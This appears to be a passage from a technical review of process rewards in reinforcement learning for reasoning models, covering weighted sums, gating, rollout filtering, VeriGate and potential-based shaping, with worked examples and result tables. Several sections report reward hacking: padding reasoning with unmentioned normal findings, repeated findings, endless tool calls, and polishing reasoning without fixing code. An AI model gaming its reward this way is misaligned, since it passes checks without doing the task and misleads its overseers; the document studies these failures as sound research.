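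This PRM did surprisingly well as a training reward. Gadetsky and colleagues compared it with a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM rewards alone, the human-labelled PRM led to reward hacking within 50 iterations, while the unsupervised one showed no sign of it throughout training. On a smaller model, the unsupervised PRM also beat checked answers by about four percentage points. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually led to hacking. The researchers have not fully explained the difference, but it is further evidence that a PRM's skill at finding errors is a poor predictor of how well it works in training.

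When experts disagree about a step, an unsupervised PRM provides one more opinion. Its judgments come from what a language model has already learned, so it may repeat a mistake common among experts, and it has no answer key to correct that mistake.

### The process reward already inside GRPO

Outcome-only training may already provide some of what these methods try to add. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove this in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* for rollouts that begin with the same words. In a group of eight rollouts with four right answers, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right rollouts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If four of the eight open with the same sentence and three of those four succeed, GRPO pushes the probability of that sentence up three times and down once, for an average advantage of +0.5. A process reward equal to the sentence's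 success rate, 0.75, would give it the same advantage, (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.5.

The two updates are identical in general if the developer makes one update per batch and gives every token equal weight. In one training run with groups of six, 99.8% of 6,700 groups contained some overlap of this kind. That figure may overstate the effect, because a group counts even if only two of its rollouts share a distinctive first word. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, every later token gets the same advantage. Sullivan and Koller found, however, that the shared portion grew during training.

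The paper also points out that in standard GRPO, an opening shared by three rollouts affects the update three times. If most of those rollouts fail, training strongly discourages the opening, even when one of them is the best in the group. The paper's variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of rollouts that share it. (This λ is not the process weight.) It beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, all on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

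Sullivan and Koller conclude from their results that GRPO may not need added step rewards. This is a reasonable challenge to Monte Carlo rewards computed from the model's own continuations, and it agrees with Setlur and colleagues' reason for using a separate prover. It does not apply to human step labels, because the hidden process reward is computed entirely from final answers and so gives full credit to a false opening that leads to right answers.

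### Whether rollouts can settle a dispute between experts

When two equally reliable experts disagree about whether a step is useful, continuations can help settle the disagreement. A step that raises several models' chances of success makes progress, and one that doesn't change them is probably a restatement. Experts who disagree over "positive" and "neutral" labels are often disagreeing about usefulness.

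Continuations are much weaker evidence than an expert's judgment about whether a step is true. If two experts disagree and are equally likely to be right, a Monte Carlo label that is right 65% of the time, whether it marks the step correct or incorrect, raises the probability of the verdict it supports from 50% to only 65%. A third expert who is independently right 84% of the time, as the simplest model implies for a kappa of 0.46, would raise it to 84%.

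A developer can still treat a large drop in success as a reason to have someone recheck the step. The drop is more informative if it appears with several models, including strong ones that could be expected to carry through a difficult but sound idea. Removing continuations that revise the step, as Xie and colleagues do, also makes the test a closer measure of whether the step itself is correct. Even then, a false statement may not cause a drop if the rest of the solution never uses it. The developer can measure how often a drop indicates an error by using steps that a proof checker has already settled.

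In medicine, continuations could systematically favour the wrong expert. Suppose two dermatologists disagree about whether a spoke-wheel pattern is visible in a confirmed carcinoma. Neither the biopsy nor the continuations can show which of them is right. A model given the step "a spoke-wheel pattern is visible" will answer "carcinoma" more often, whether or not the pattern is there, so the label will favour the dermatologist who reported the pattern even if the other one was right.

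## Adding the two signals with a fixed or falling weight

Whether step scores come from experts or from rollouts, the simplest way to use them in training is the weighted sum introduced earlier:

R = (1 − λ) × outcome reward + λ × process reward.

Suppose the process reward is a solution's average step score, and a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones.

| Rollout | Step score | R at λ = 0.5 | R at λ = 0.9 |
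|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| B: right answer | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| C: wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| D: wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The two right answers score highest when λ is 0.5, but when λ is 0.9, C's wrong answer scores higher than B's right one. The group's average is then 0.59, with C above it and B below it, so GRPO makes C's answer more likely and B's less likely.

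### When a right answer stays ahead

B gains 1 − λ over C for its answer and loses λ × (0.9 − 0.4) on its steps, so it stays ahead as long as λ is below 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. In general, a right answer beats a wrong one whose step score is higher by d whenever λ is below 1/(1 + d). Since d is at most 1, any λ below the earlier limit of 0.5 keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one. This holds even if all the step labels are wrong, so the limit is useful when experts disagree.

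The guarantee fails if the process reward has a wider range than the outcome reward. Suppose a developer adds up the step scores instead of averaging them. A wrong answer with ten steps at 0.9 then gets 9 points for its steps, while a right answer with three perfect steps gets 3. The right answer gets the higher total reward only if λ is below 1/(1 + 6), or about 0.14.

The outcome also has to be a clear pass or fail. If two outcomes score 0.45 and 0.40, the better one leads by only 0.05 × (1 − λ). If the worse one has a step score 0.5 higher, the order reverses once λ exceeds about 0.09.

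Even with λ below 0.5, a right answer can score below its group's average. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are right. Six of them have step scores of 0.9, while the seventh and the wrong answer both have 0.3. At a λ of 0.25, the seventh right answer scores 0.825, far above the wrong answer's 0.075 but below the group's average of 0.844, so GRPO makes it less likely. This is useful if the seventh answer's steps are faulty, but if the 0.3 came from one unusually strict expert, training discourages a sound solution. The more often the model succeeds, the smaller λ has to be to prevent this.

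The guarantee also depends on whether the developer standardises the rewards before or after adding them. Standardising the sum does not change the order of the rollouts, but standardising each reward first can, because dividing the step scores by their own standard deviation magnifies small differences.

For example, suppose four of eight rollouts are right. One right answer has a step score of 0.69, one wrong answer has 0.71, and the other six rollouts have 0.70. The standard deviation of the step scores is 0.005, so the first two get standardised process scores of −2 and +2. Right and wrong answers get standardised outcome scores of +1 and −1. With λ at 0.4, the right answer scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 and the wrong one scores +0.2. The wrong answer ranks higher because of a 0.02 difference in step scores. In the plain weighted sum, the right answer would score 0.876 and the wrong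 one 0.284.

In a group of G rollouts, two standardised step scores can differ by up to √(2G), but the standardised scores of right and wrong answers may differ by only 2. The safe limit for λ is therefore 2/(2 + √(2G)), which is 0.33 for 8 rollouts, 0.26 for 16 and 0.15 for 64.

Separate standardisation and Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, both keep λ effective when all the answers agree, but Dr. GRPO also preserves the order of the rollouts. A developer who wants a small λ to mean a small influence therefore has good reason to choose Dr. GRPO.

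### The same sum in supervised training

Image-recognition researchers were adding answer and feature signals together before reasoning models became common. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named features from an image, then computes its answer from those features alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. In one of their tests, a model graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting features such as bone spurs. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and a doctor could correct a feature and see how the grade changed.

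Developers can train both parts of such a model together by minimising

total loss = task loss + λ × feature loss,

where each loss measures prediction errors. This λ can exceed 1. A value of 1 gives the two losses equal weight, like 0.5 in the weighted sum, and a value of 10 corresponds to 0.91. The ranking guarantee has no counterpart here, because the model learns from given labels and not by comparing its own attempts.

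Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong feature labels. They used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 features, such as wing colour, and flipped each feature label at random with a fixed probability. They also changed the species labels at the same rate, but flipping the feature labels alone reduced accuracy almost as much. The table shows accuracy for two ways of training. In separate training, one part of the model learns the features from the photographs and the other learns the species from the feature labels. The kappas are calculated as if each feature were present half the time.

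| Feature labels flipped | κ of two labellers with this error rate | Species right, separate training | Features right, separate training | Species right, joint training | Features right, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 57.7% | 93.8% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 23.3% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 4.0% | 85.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

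With unaltered labels, separate training got 74.3% of species and 96.5% of features right. At the highest noise level, it identified almost no species. Joint training still identified half of them, but its features were only slightly more accurate than coin flips. In joint training, errors about the species also change how the model predicts the features. The model can then depart from the feature labels wherever this helps it name the bird, so its features gradually stop meaning what their names suggest.

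The rarity of some features helps explain the damage. If a feature is present in 10% of photographs and 40% of its labels are flipped, only 14% of the "present" labels are right. Park and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the features. In separate training with 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted these features correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential features were all in this 23%. A good average accuracy across features can therefore hide failures on the features that most affect the answer.

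Correcting the features afterwards could not fully repair a model trained on wrong labels. With every feature corrected, a model trained on clean labels classified 99.8% of birds correctly, but one trained with 40% of labels flipped classified only 53.1% correctly. With 20% flipped, correcting the ten features with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while correcting ten at random raised it to only 62.1%. This suggests that experts' time is best spent on the labels where the model's predictions are uncertain, although the corrections in this test were always right.

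Consistent errors had a different effect. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT list the features of each species, and its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on them still identified 68.5% of birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. This is probably because ChatGPT labelled whole species, so every bird of a species had the same mistakes and the model could still use the features to tell species apart. However, the model's explanations would have misled anyone who relied on them.

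### A loss that tolerates wrong feature labels

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, study the case closest to disputed steps, where the answers are right but the feature labels are unreliable. They keep the sum of the two losses but replace the feature loss. At each training step, the model draws a value for each feature from its own predicted probabilities. If the draw differs from the label, the model moves towards the label; otherwise the label has no effect.

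Let p be the probability the model gives the labelled value. The usual loss produces an update proportional to 1 − p. The new loss produces an average update proportional to (1 − p)², because the draw differs from the label with probability 1 − p. Penaloza and colleagues prove that, as a result, wrong labels disturb the model less than under the usual loss.

The proof is limited because updates from correct labels shrink too. Updates also shrink least when the model gives a label a low probability, which is when the label is most likely to be wrong. If p is 0.1, the update falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

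The formula also makes predictions more cautious. If labellers mark a feature as present in 80% of similar images, the usual loss trains the model to predict 80%. The new loss trains it to predict 67%, where 0.8 × (1 − p)² equals 0.2 × p². A developer who wants the model to reproduce a soft label would have to correct for this.

Experiments provide better evidence that the method helps. In one test on the bird photographs, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels that the original labellers had been most confident about, and up to 40% of those they had been least confident about. Accuracy on species was 79.3% with the new loss and 73.3% with the usual loss. Most of this advantage was also present without the added errors, when the scores were 80.0% and 75.3%.

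The advantage was larger when the researchers altered labels within groups of related features, for example by changing brown wings to red. With 40% of the groups altered, accuracy was 78.0% with the new loss and 68.2% with the usual one. But while the new loss's accuracy on species was only two points lower than with unaltered data, its average AUC for the features fell from 0.952 to 0.695, a drop that a developer who checked only the answers would hardly notice.

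The same damage can be harder to detect in a reasoning model. A concept bottleneck model has to compute its answer from the features, but a reasoning model can reach an answer without relying on every step it writes. Bad step labels may therefore harm its answers less than these experiments suggest, even though its steps are no more reliable.

### Five weights on primary-school mathematics

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied λ while training Qwen2.5-0.5B with reinforcement learning on the GSM8K word problems, using five rollouts per problem. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions but examined the reasoning on only 45.

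| λ | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning | Average difference in length from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not given | not given |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not given | not given |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

Accuracy was highest at λ = 1, where only the steps counted, even though that setting gives no protection against rewarding wrong answers. The two rewards probably seldom conflicted in this study. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so a model that learns to match the reference steps also learns to get the answer right. The process reward also let the model learn from groups with no right answer, which are common when such a small model is trained with only five rollouts per problem.

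Training on the steps alone produced the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning. Palandye and colleagues claim in their abstract that it made the reasoning more valid, but their figures show the opposite. The process-only model often repeated steps or contradicted itself, despite the penalty for length. Giving the answer 10% of the weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the share of solutions with valid reasoning from 22% to 60%. With only 45 questions, the size of this increase is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone.

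The dip at a λ of 0.1 is harder to interpret. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards pulled the model in different directions. The 4.5-point gap from outcome-only training is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from the number of test questions. Variation between training runs could account for some of the gap. A λ of 0.1 is also a bigger change from outcome-only training than it seems, because under standard GRPO the step scores alone determine the training signal in unanimous groups.

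These results are limited evidence about disputed steps, because every label came from a single reference solution. For example, a reference might calculate 3 × 4 = 12, 3 × 5 = 15 and 12 + 15 = 27. A model that writes 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 × 9 = 27 is equally correct, but only one of its two steps matches. Two experts might disagree about which method is clearer, but the reward always favours the reference. The study shows how much step rewards can help a very small model when the labels are consistent and closely tied to the answer. The best λ could be much lower if the labels varied between experts, or if a stronger model solved these problems often enough to learn from the answers.

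### Reducing the weight during training

A developer can also use the step scores early in training, when the model has the most to learn from them, and then remove them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this on film-trailer editing. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, inspected film clips with software tools and carried out one of four tasks: selecting shots, ordering them, choosing where to cut, or finishing the sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, another AI model, scored each turn. Depending on the task, the outcome score came from automatic comparisons with the real trailer, a different AI judge, or both.

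The researchers standardised the two rewards separately, then gave the outcome reward a weight of 1 and the process reward a weight of 0.5, which corresponds to a λ of one third in the weighted sum. In one run, the process weight stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there.

| Training | Average score on the three shorter tasks | Score on sound and transitions | Overall score | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off before finishing |
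|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Constant process weight | 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Falling process weight | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a constant weight, the model learned to look at more images, reason for longer and correct itself more often, all of which the judge rewarded. It then took these behaviors too far, calling tools to gather evidence until it used up its allowance, often without producing an edit. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

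This study met neither condition for the ranking guarantee, because Zhao and colleagues standardised the rewards separately and used graded outcomes. The process reward also did not directly penalise extra work, because it compared each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other rollouts. The researchers averaged three judge scores for every turn, which reduces random error but not a consistent preference for more inspection.

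Reducing the weight to zero removed most of this problem and gave the best overall score. But nearly nine tenths of the improvement over outcome-only training came from sound and transitions, the only task scored entirely by an AI judge. On the three shorter tasks, the two methods were almost equal. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the constant-weight run go wrong, which gave the falling weight an advantage that a developer starting a new task wouldn't have. They tested only one constant weight, so a smaller one might also have worked.

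The gain may have been larger on sound and transitions because outcome-only GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same credit, so it has more trouble learning from rollouts that mix good work with bad. These tasks were by far the longest, averaging 87 turns before training. The process judge rated 17% of those turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks. This explanation fits the earlier argument that step labels are most useful on long problems, although the ratings came from the same judge that supplied the process reward.

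Unanimous groups are another reason to reduce λ. If they become more common during mixed training, as they did in Tan and colleagues' outcome-only run, a constant λ gives the step labels more influence as the model needs them less. Under standard GRPO, λ cancels in these groups, so reducing it has no effect there unless the developer sets it to zero or uses Dr. GRPO.

A falling weight suits a developer who mainly wants right answers, because final updates that reward only the answer can correct harmful habits learned from mistaken step labels. The effects of those labels can persist, since the model trained with a falling weight made about twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model even after 20 updates without a process reward. Removing the process reward is riskier if the aim is sound reasoning, because nothing in the final updates discourages a shortcut that reaches the right answer.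 Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the model's reasoning was sound.

### How models exploit step scores

In medicine, step scores can grade a model separately on different parts of a radiologist's work. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained a model to examine a chest X-ray region by region. The model draws a box around each region, describes what it shows, and then combines these findings into a report. One reward measures how well each box overlaps the correct one. Another uses RadGraph-F1, which extracts medical statements from the model's description and the reference findings and checks how many match.

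Using either reward alone led to reward hacking. With only the location reward, the model drew its boxes in the right places but repeated the same finding for different regions. With only the findings reward, it attached correct findings to the wrong regions. The final reports, also scored by RadGraph-F1, got 20.7 with the location reward and 20.3 with the findings reward, both slightly below the 21.2 from training with neither. Using both rewards, and crediting a finding only if its box was roughly right, raised the score to 23.7.

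These differences are small, and one of them is doubtful. The scores for the findings reward alone are the same on all five measures as those from another test, in which the model supposedly also had a location reward but no minimum overlap. Musinguzi and colleagues may have reported the same run twice under different descriptions. The repeated findings are more convincing evidence of hacking, because they follow directly from a reward that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

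In a larger experiment, the researchers rewarded the final report, the region-by-region reasoning, or both, and RadGraph-F1 was 21.0, 23.2 and 27.9, respectively. RadGraph-F1 was also a training reward, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what it measures. Rewarding both instead of the report alone raised ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, only from 26.2 to 26.8.

The reward treats one radiologist's report as the truth. If that radiologist overlooked a faint shadow, a model that reported it would lose credit. The reference also doesn't record how many other radiologists would have agreed, so the reward penalises a disputed finding as heavily as an invented one.

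An earlier system, *ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation and leaves another opening for reward hacking. It adds together a reward for the right answer, a reward for the correct format and a process reward, which is the share of the model's stated observations that match the radiologist's report. The answer and the observations have equal weight, as with a λ of 0.5, so a right answer with no correct observations earns the same reward as a wrong answer whose observations are all correct. The model's reasoning score was 0.525 with the process reward and 0.512 without it, but that score is the average of three measures, one of which is the process reward.

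The rule for observations also accepts any statement that something is normal if the report doesn't mention it, on the assumption that radiologists may omit normal findings but rarely miss abnormal ones. This is reasonable for a single statement, but a model could raise its score by adding many. If one of its two observations is wrong, it scores 0.5. Adding six remarks about normal structures that the report doesn't mention would raise the score to 0.875 without correcting the mistake. Leaving out every difficult observation would also raise the score, because the reward doesn't penalise omissions.

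A λ below 0.5 does not prevent this kind of hacking, because the model can pad its reasoning and still get the answer right. At any λ above zero, a padded right answer gets a higher reward than an unpadded one. Developers therefore need to track things the reward doesn't measure, such as the number of steps, repeated findings and important omissions. If experts disagree about what counts as padding, at least some of them should judge the solutions without seeing the step scores.

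## Letting the checked answer control the step reward

A weighted sum rewards high step scores even when the answer is wrong. Developers have tried three ways to limit the harm this can cause. They can use the checked answer to determine when step scores count, use the scores only to choose which rollouts to train on, or design the step rewards so that they cancel out over a complete solution.

The four rollouts from the previous section show how these designs differ. A and B have right answers and step scores of 0.9 and 0.4. C and D have wrong answers and step scores of 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward depends only on the answer, GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1.

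### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

Under *gating*, a rollout earns its process reward only if its answer passes the check. *ReCode* uses this formula to train models that write programs:

R = format reward + outcome reward + (process reward if the program passes every test, otherwise 0).

The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the program are in the required places. All four rollouts would earn it, so the table leaves it out.

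| Rollout | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, step score 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.27 |
| B: right answer, step score 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.68 |
| C: wrong answer, step score 0.9 | 0 | −0.98 |
| D: wrong answer, step score 0.2 | 0 | −0.98 |

The gate cancels the process reward of every wrong answer, so C's high step score adds nothing to its reward. A wrong answer therefore can't outrank a right one at any process weight.

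The process reward in ReCode comes from a model that scores the reasoning as a whole. To create its training data, the researchers had a language model write reasoning for coding problems, then produce an improved version and a version with a subtle flaw, such as a factual error or a missing link in the argument. The reward model learned from pairs of these versions. If it scores the better version s₁ and the worse one s₂, its loss is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ converts the difference into a probability. A lead of 2 points corresponds to 88% confidence that the version scored s₁ is better.

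The resulting judge was weak, picking the sounder reasoning in 62.6% of 219 natural pairs that two people had checked, where guessing would give 50%. It still helped when combined with the gate. Averaged over nine coding scores, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 50.4% to 54.9% with outcome-only training and to 58.5% with gating. In one example, the outcome-only model's reasoning left out the need for a perfect-square test to handle negative numbers, while the gated model's reasoning covered them at the start.

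The same reward model also raised a mathematics model's average from 48.0% to 51.5%, but this is weaker evidence because more than half of the gain came from two extra correct answers on one competition's 30 questions.

The researchers also tried adding the process reward to the outcome reward without a gate. Both rewards ran from 0 to 1, so this was equivalent to a λ of 0.5, and a wrong answer could at best tie with a right one. But the process score still rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance stagnated. This may be partly because, in groups where every program failed, the model could earn more by making its reasoning look better without fixing the program. A softer gate, which multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one.

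### What the gate costs

Gating gives a failed attempt no credit for its good steps. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 85% of the time. The gated reward is then zero for all eight.

If only one answer in the group is right, the model still learns, but not from the step scores. The right answer may earn 1.4 or 1.9 while the others earn nothing, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same either way. The step scores affect the update only if at least two answers are right. In a group of eight, this happens 96% of the time if the model succeeds in half its attempts, 19% if it succeeds in one in ten, and 1% if it succeeds in one in fifty.

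ReCode's results roughly fit this pattern. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, gating scored 68.3% on easy problems and 20.8% on medium ones, compared with 58.5% and 15.1% for outcome-only training. Both scored 9.7% on hard problems. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, gating made no difference on easy problems and helped mainly on medium ones.

Gating can also discourage a right answer if its reward falls below the group's average. Under ReCode's formula, every right answer earns between 1 and 2 points, so this can happen only when more than half of the group's answers are right. When all of them are right, the step scores alone determine the update, as they would in a weighted sum.

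Other weights can make a gated reward more likely to discourage a sound answer. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to answer questions about images with the reward

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × outcome + 0.75 × outcome × process × (1 + 0.15 × consistency).

The process reward is the share of steps whose results match those in a reference solution, in the same order. Each reference result counts only once, so padding a solution with extra or repeated steps lowers its score. Consistency is 1 if the last step's result matches the stated answer.

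Suppose a five-step solution uses a valid alternative method and matches the reference only at the last step. It earns 0.42, excluding the format reward, while a correct solution that matches at every step earns 1.11. If this solution is one of four correct attempts out of eight, and the other three correct attempts match at every step, the group's average is 0.47. Because 0.42 is below that average, training discourages the alternative method even though nobody found an error in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternatives can receive incomplete credit.

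The full training procedure raised average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.4 percentage points on models of three sizes. But it also included supervised training and exercises in finding errors, and it wasn't compared with outcome-only reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the gated reward helped.

### Choosing which rollouts to train on

Step scores can also influence training without entering the reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give the example of a puzzle about finding a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. A model began by weighing the first two against the last two, which can't balance even if all the coins are genuine. It still gave the right answer of two weighings. Their method, PROF, tries to leave such solutions out of training.

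1. Sample more rollouts than training will use, and check their answers.
2. Have a PRM score every step, and average the scores for each rollout. Subtract a penalty if the solution has only one step or too many.
3. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. Decide how many of each to keep, as close to equal numbers as possible.
5. Keep the right answers with the highest averages. Choose the wrong answers at random or by their step scores.
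6. Run GRPO on the remaining rollouts, using only the outcome reward.

If PROF keeps two of the four example rollouts, it keeps one right answer, A. When it also filters wrong answers, it is meant to keep those with the weakest steps, so it keeps D, though the published algorithm's formula, read literally, would keep C. A then gets an advantage of +1 and D gets −1, while B and C don't affect the update. A doubtful step score can therefore remove a right answer from training, but it can't directly push the model away from that answer.

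Ye and colleagues compared PROF with outcome-only GRPO and with a reward that added 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Outcome only | Step scores added to the reward | Filtering right answers only | Filtering both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
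| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward led to long, repetitive solutions and lower accuracy than using no step scores. Filtering only the right answers helped all three models, while filtering both right and wrong answers slightly hurt the Llama model. PROF generates and scores rollouts that it then discards, but it still led by almost two points when the researchers compared methods using the same amount of compute.

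The method also worked with a weaker PRM. With a smaller PRM in place of the 7-billion-parameter one, filtering still brought the 7B model to between 50.5% and 51.0%. Random filtering did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so the step scores helped. That result also suggests that filtering with uninformative scores would do little harm.

PROF's effect on the soundness of the reasoning is less impressive. Before training, an AI judge found flaws in 26.3% of the 7B model's right answers. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed. After training, the judge found flaws in 8% of right answers from outcome-only GRPO and 6% of those from PROF. The before and after figures come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that training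 on answers alone accounts for most of the reduction in flaws.

PROF's filtering doesn't change which right answers train the model when there are too few to discard any. If PROF keeps four of eight rollouts and only two are right, it keeps both, however poor their steps. As with outcome-only GRPO, the model learns nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

A consistent bias in the PRM can still do harm. If the PRM always gives a valid but unusual method a low score, PROF will drop that method whenever enough conventional solutions are available. The model is then rewarded mostly for the conventional method and may gradually stop using the other one.

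### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Gating and filtering do little for problems that a model never solves. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder set. One pass of GRPO training through the problems lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

VeriGate uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it runs ordinary GRPO, so A and B get +1 and C and D get −1. If all the answers are right, it treats the problem as already solved and does nothing. If all are wrong, it gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end, then standardises these sums across the group. If all four example rollouts had failed the answer check, their step scores would have determined the whole update.

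Agrawal and colleagues prove that the update stays the same if all the sums in a group rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor. This removes one kind of reward hacking, but it doesn't cover a PRM that scores each step too high, because longer solutions have more steps to add up. For example, if every step of a three-step solution scores 0.8, the first step gets a sum of 2.4. If every step of a six-step solution scores 0.5, the first step gets 3.0. The first step of the longer solution therefore gets more credit, although the PRM scored each of its steps lower.

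These are the 1.5B model's results, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome only | 26.6% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, replacing the outcome | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

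Restricting the PRM to failed groups made the biggest difference. It raised accuracy by about 17 points for the whole-solution score and by 6 points for VeriGate's step rewards. VeriGate beat outcome-only methods by smaller margins, 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. With a 7B model, it beat GRPO by 1.6 points.

The paper's abstract gives improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. For the 7B model, one more correct answer on a 30-question competition counts as a gain of 50%.

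Another experiment shows more clearly that step scores can help when right answers are absent. The researchers trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed in every attempt after initial training. VeriGate reached 35.0% on a separate test set, compared with 20.0% for outcome-only GRPO. Replacing the outcome reward with the PRM's score worked about as well, at 36.4%.

VeriGate appeared to reduce reward hacking. The PRM used in training gave higher scores to solutions from the model trained directly on its scores (0.508) than to VeriGate's (0.201). A second PRM gave higher scores to VeriGate's solutions (0.142) than to the other model's (0.033). But fewer than 2% of either model's answers were right in this comparison, so it is better evidence of how another PRM scores the solutions than of whether they are correct.

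If the step labels are disputed, VeriGate relies on them where they are probably least trustworthy, in groups where every attempt has failed. Those groups have no right answer to counteract a bad label. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, and ProcessBench's experts also agreed less often on harder problems.

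### Step rewards that cancel out

Rewarding progress can distract a learner from its goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. Suppose each move loses 1 point and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Riding forward then gains 2 points and riding back loses 1, so each round trip gains a net 1 point. If moving away also loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2.

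Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For a reasoning model, the state is the problem and everything written so far, and the potential could be a PRM's estimate of how sound the work is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

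F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This is *potential-based shaping*.

Suppose a solution starts at s₀, the bare problem, and finishes at s_T after T steps. With discounting, its extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the developer sets the potential of every finished solution to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every solution to the problem. Subtracting the same amount from every solution's reward can't change which policy has the highest expected reward.

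The proof does not require accurate potentials, so even random step scores would leave the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

Suppose the potential in each of the four rollouts starts at 0.5, equals the rollout's step score just before the final answer, and is zero once the solution is finished. With γ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

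| Rollout | Extra reward for the reasoning | Extra reward for finishing | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

GRPO would again give A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets the same total reward as a sound one. Shaping therefore suits a developer who wants only right answers, but it can't make sound reasoning a goal in itself.

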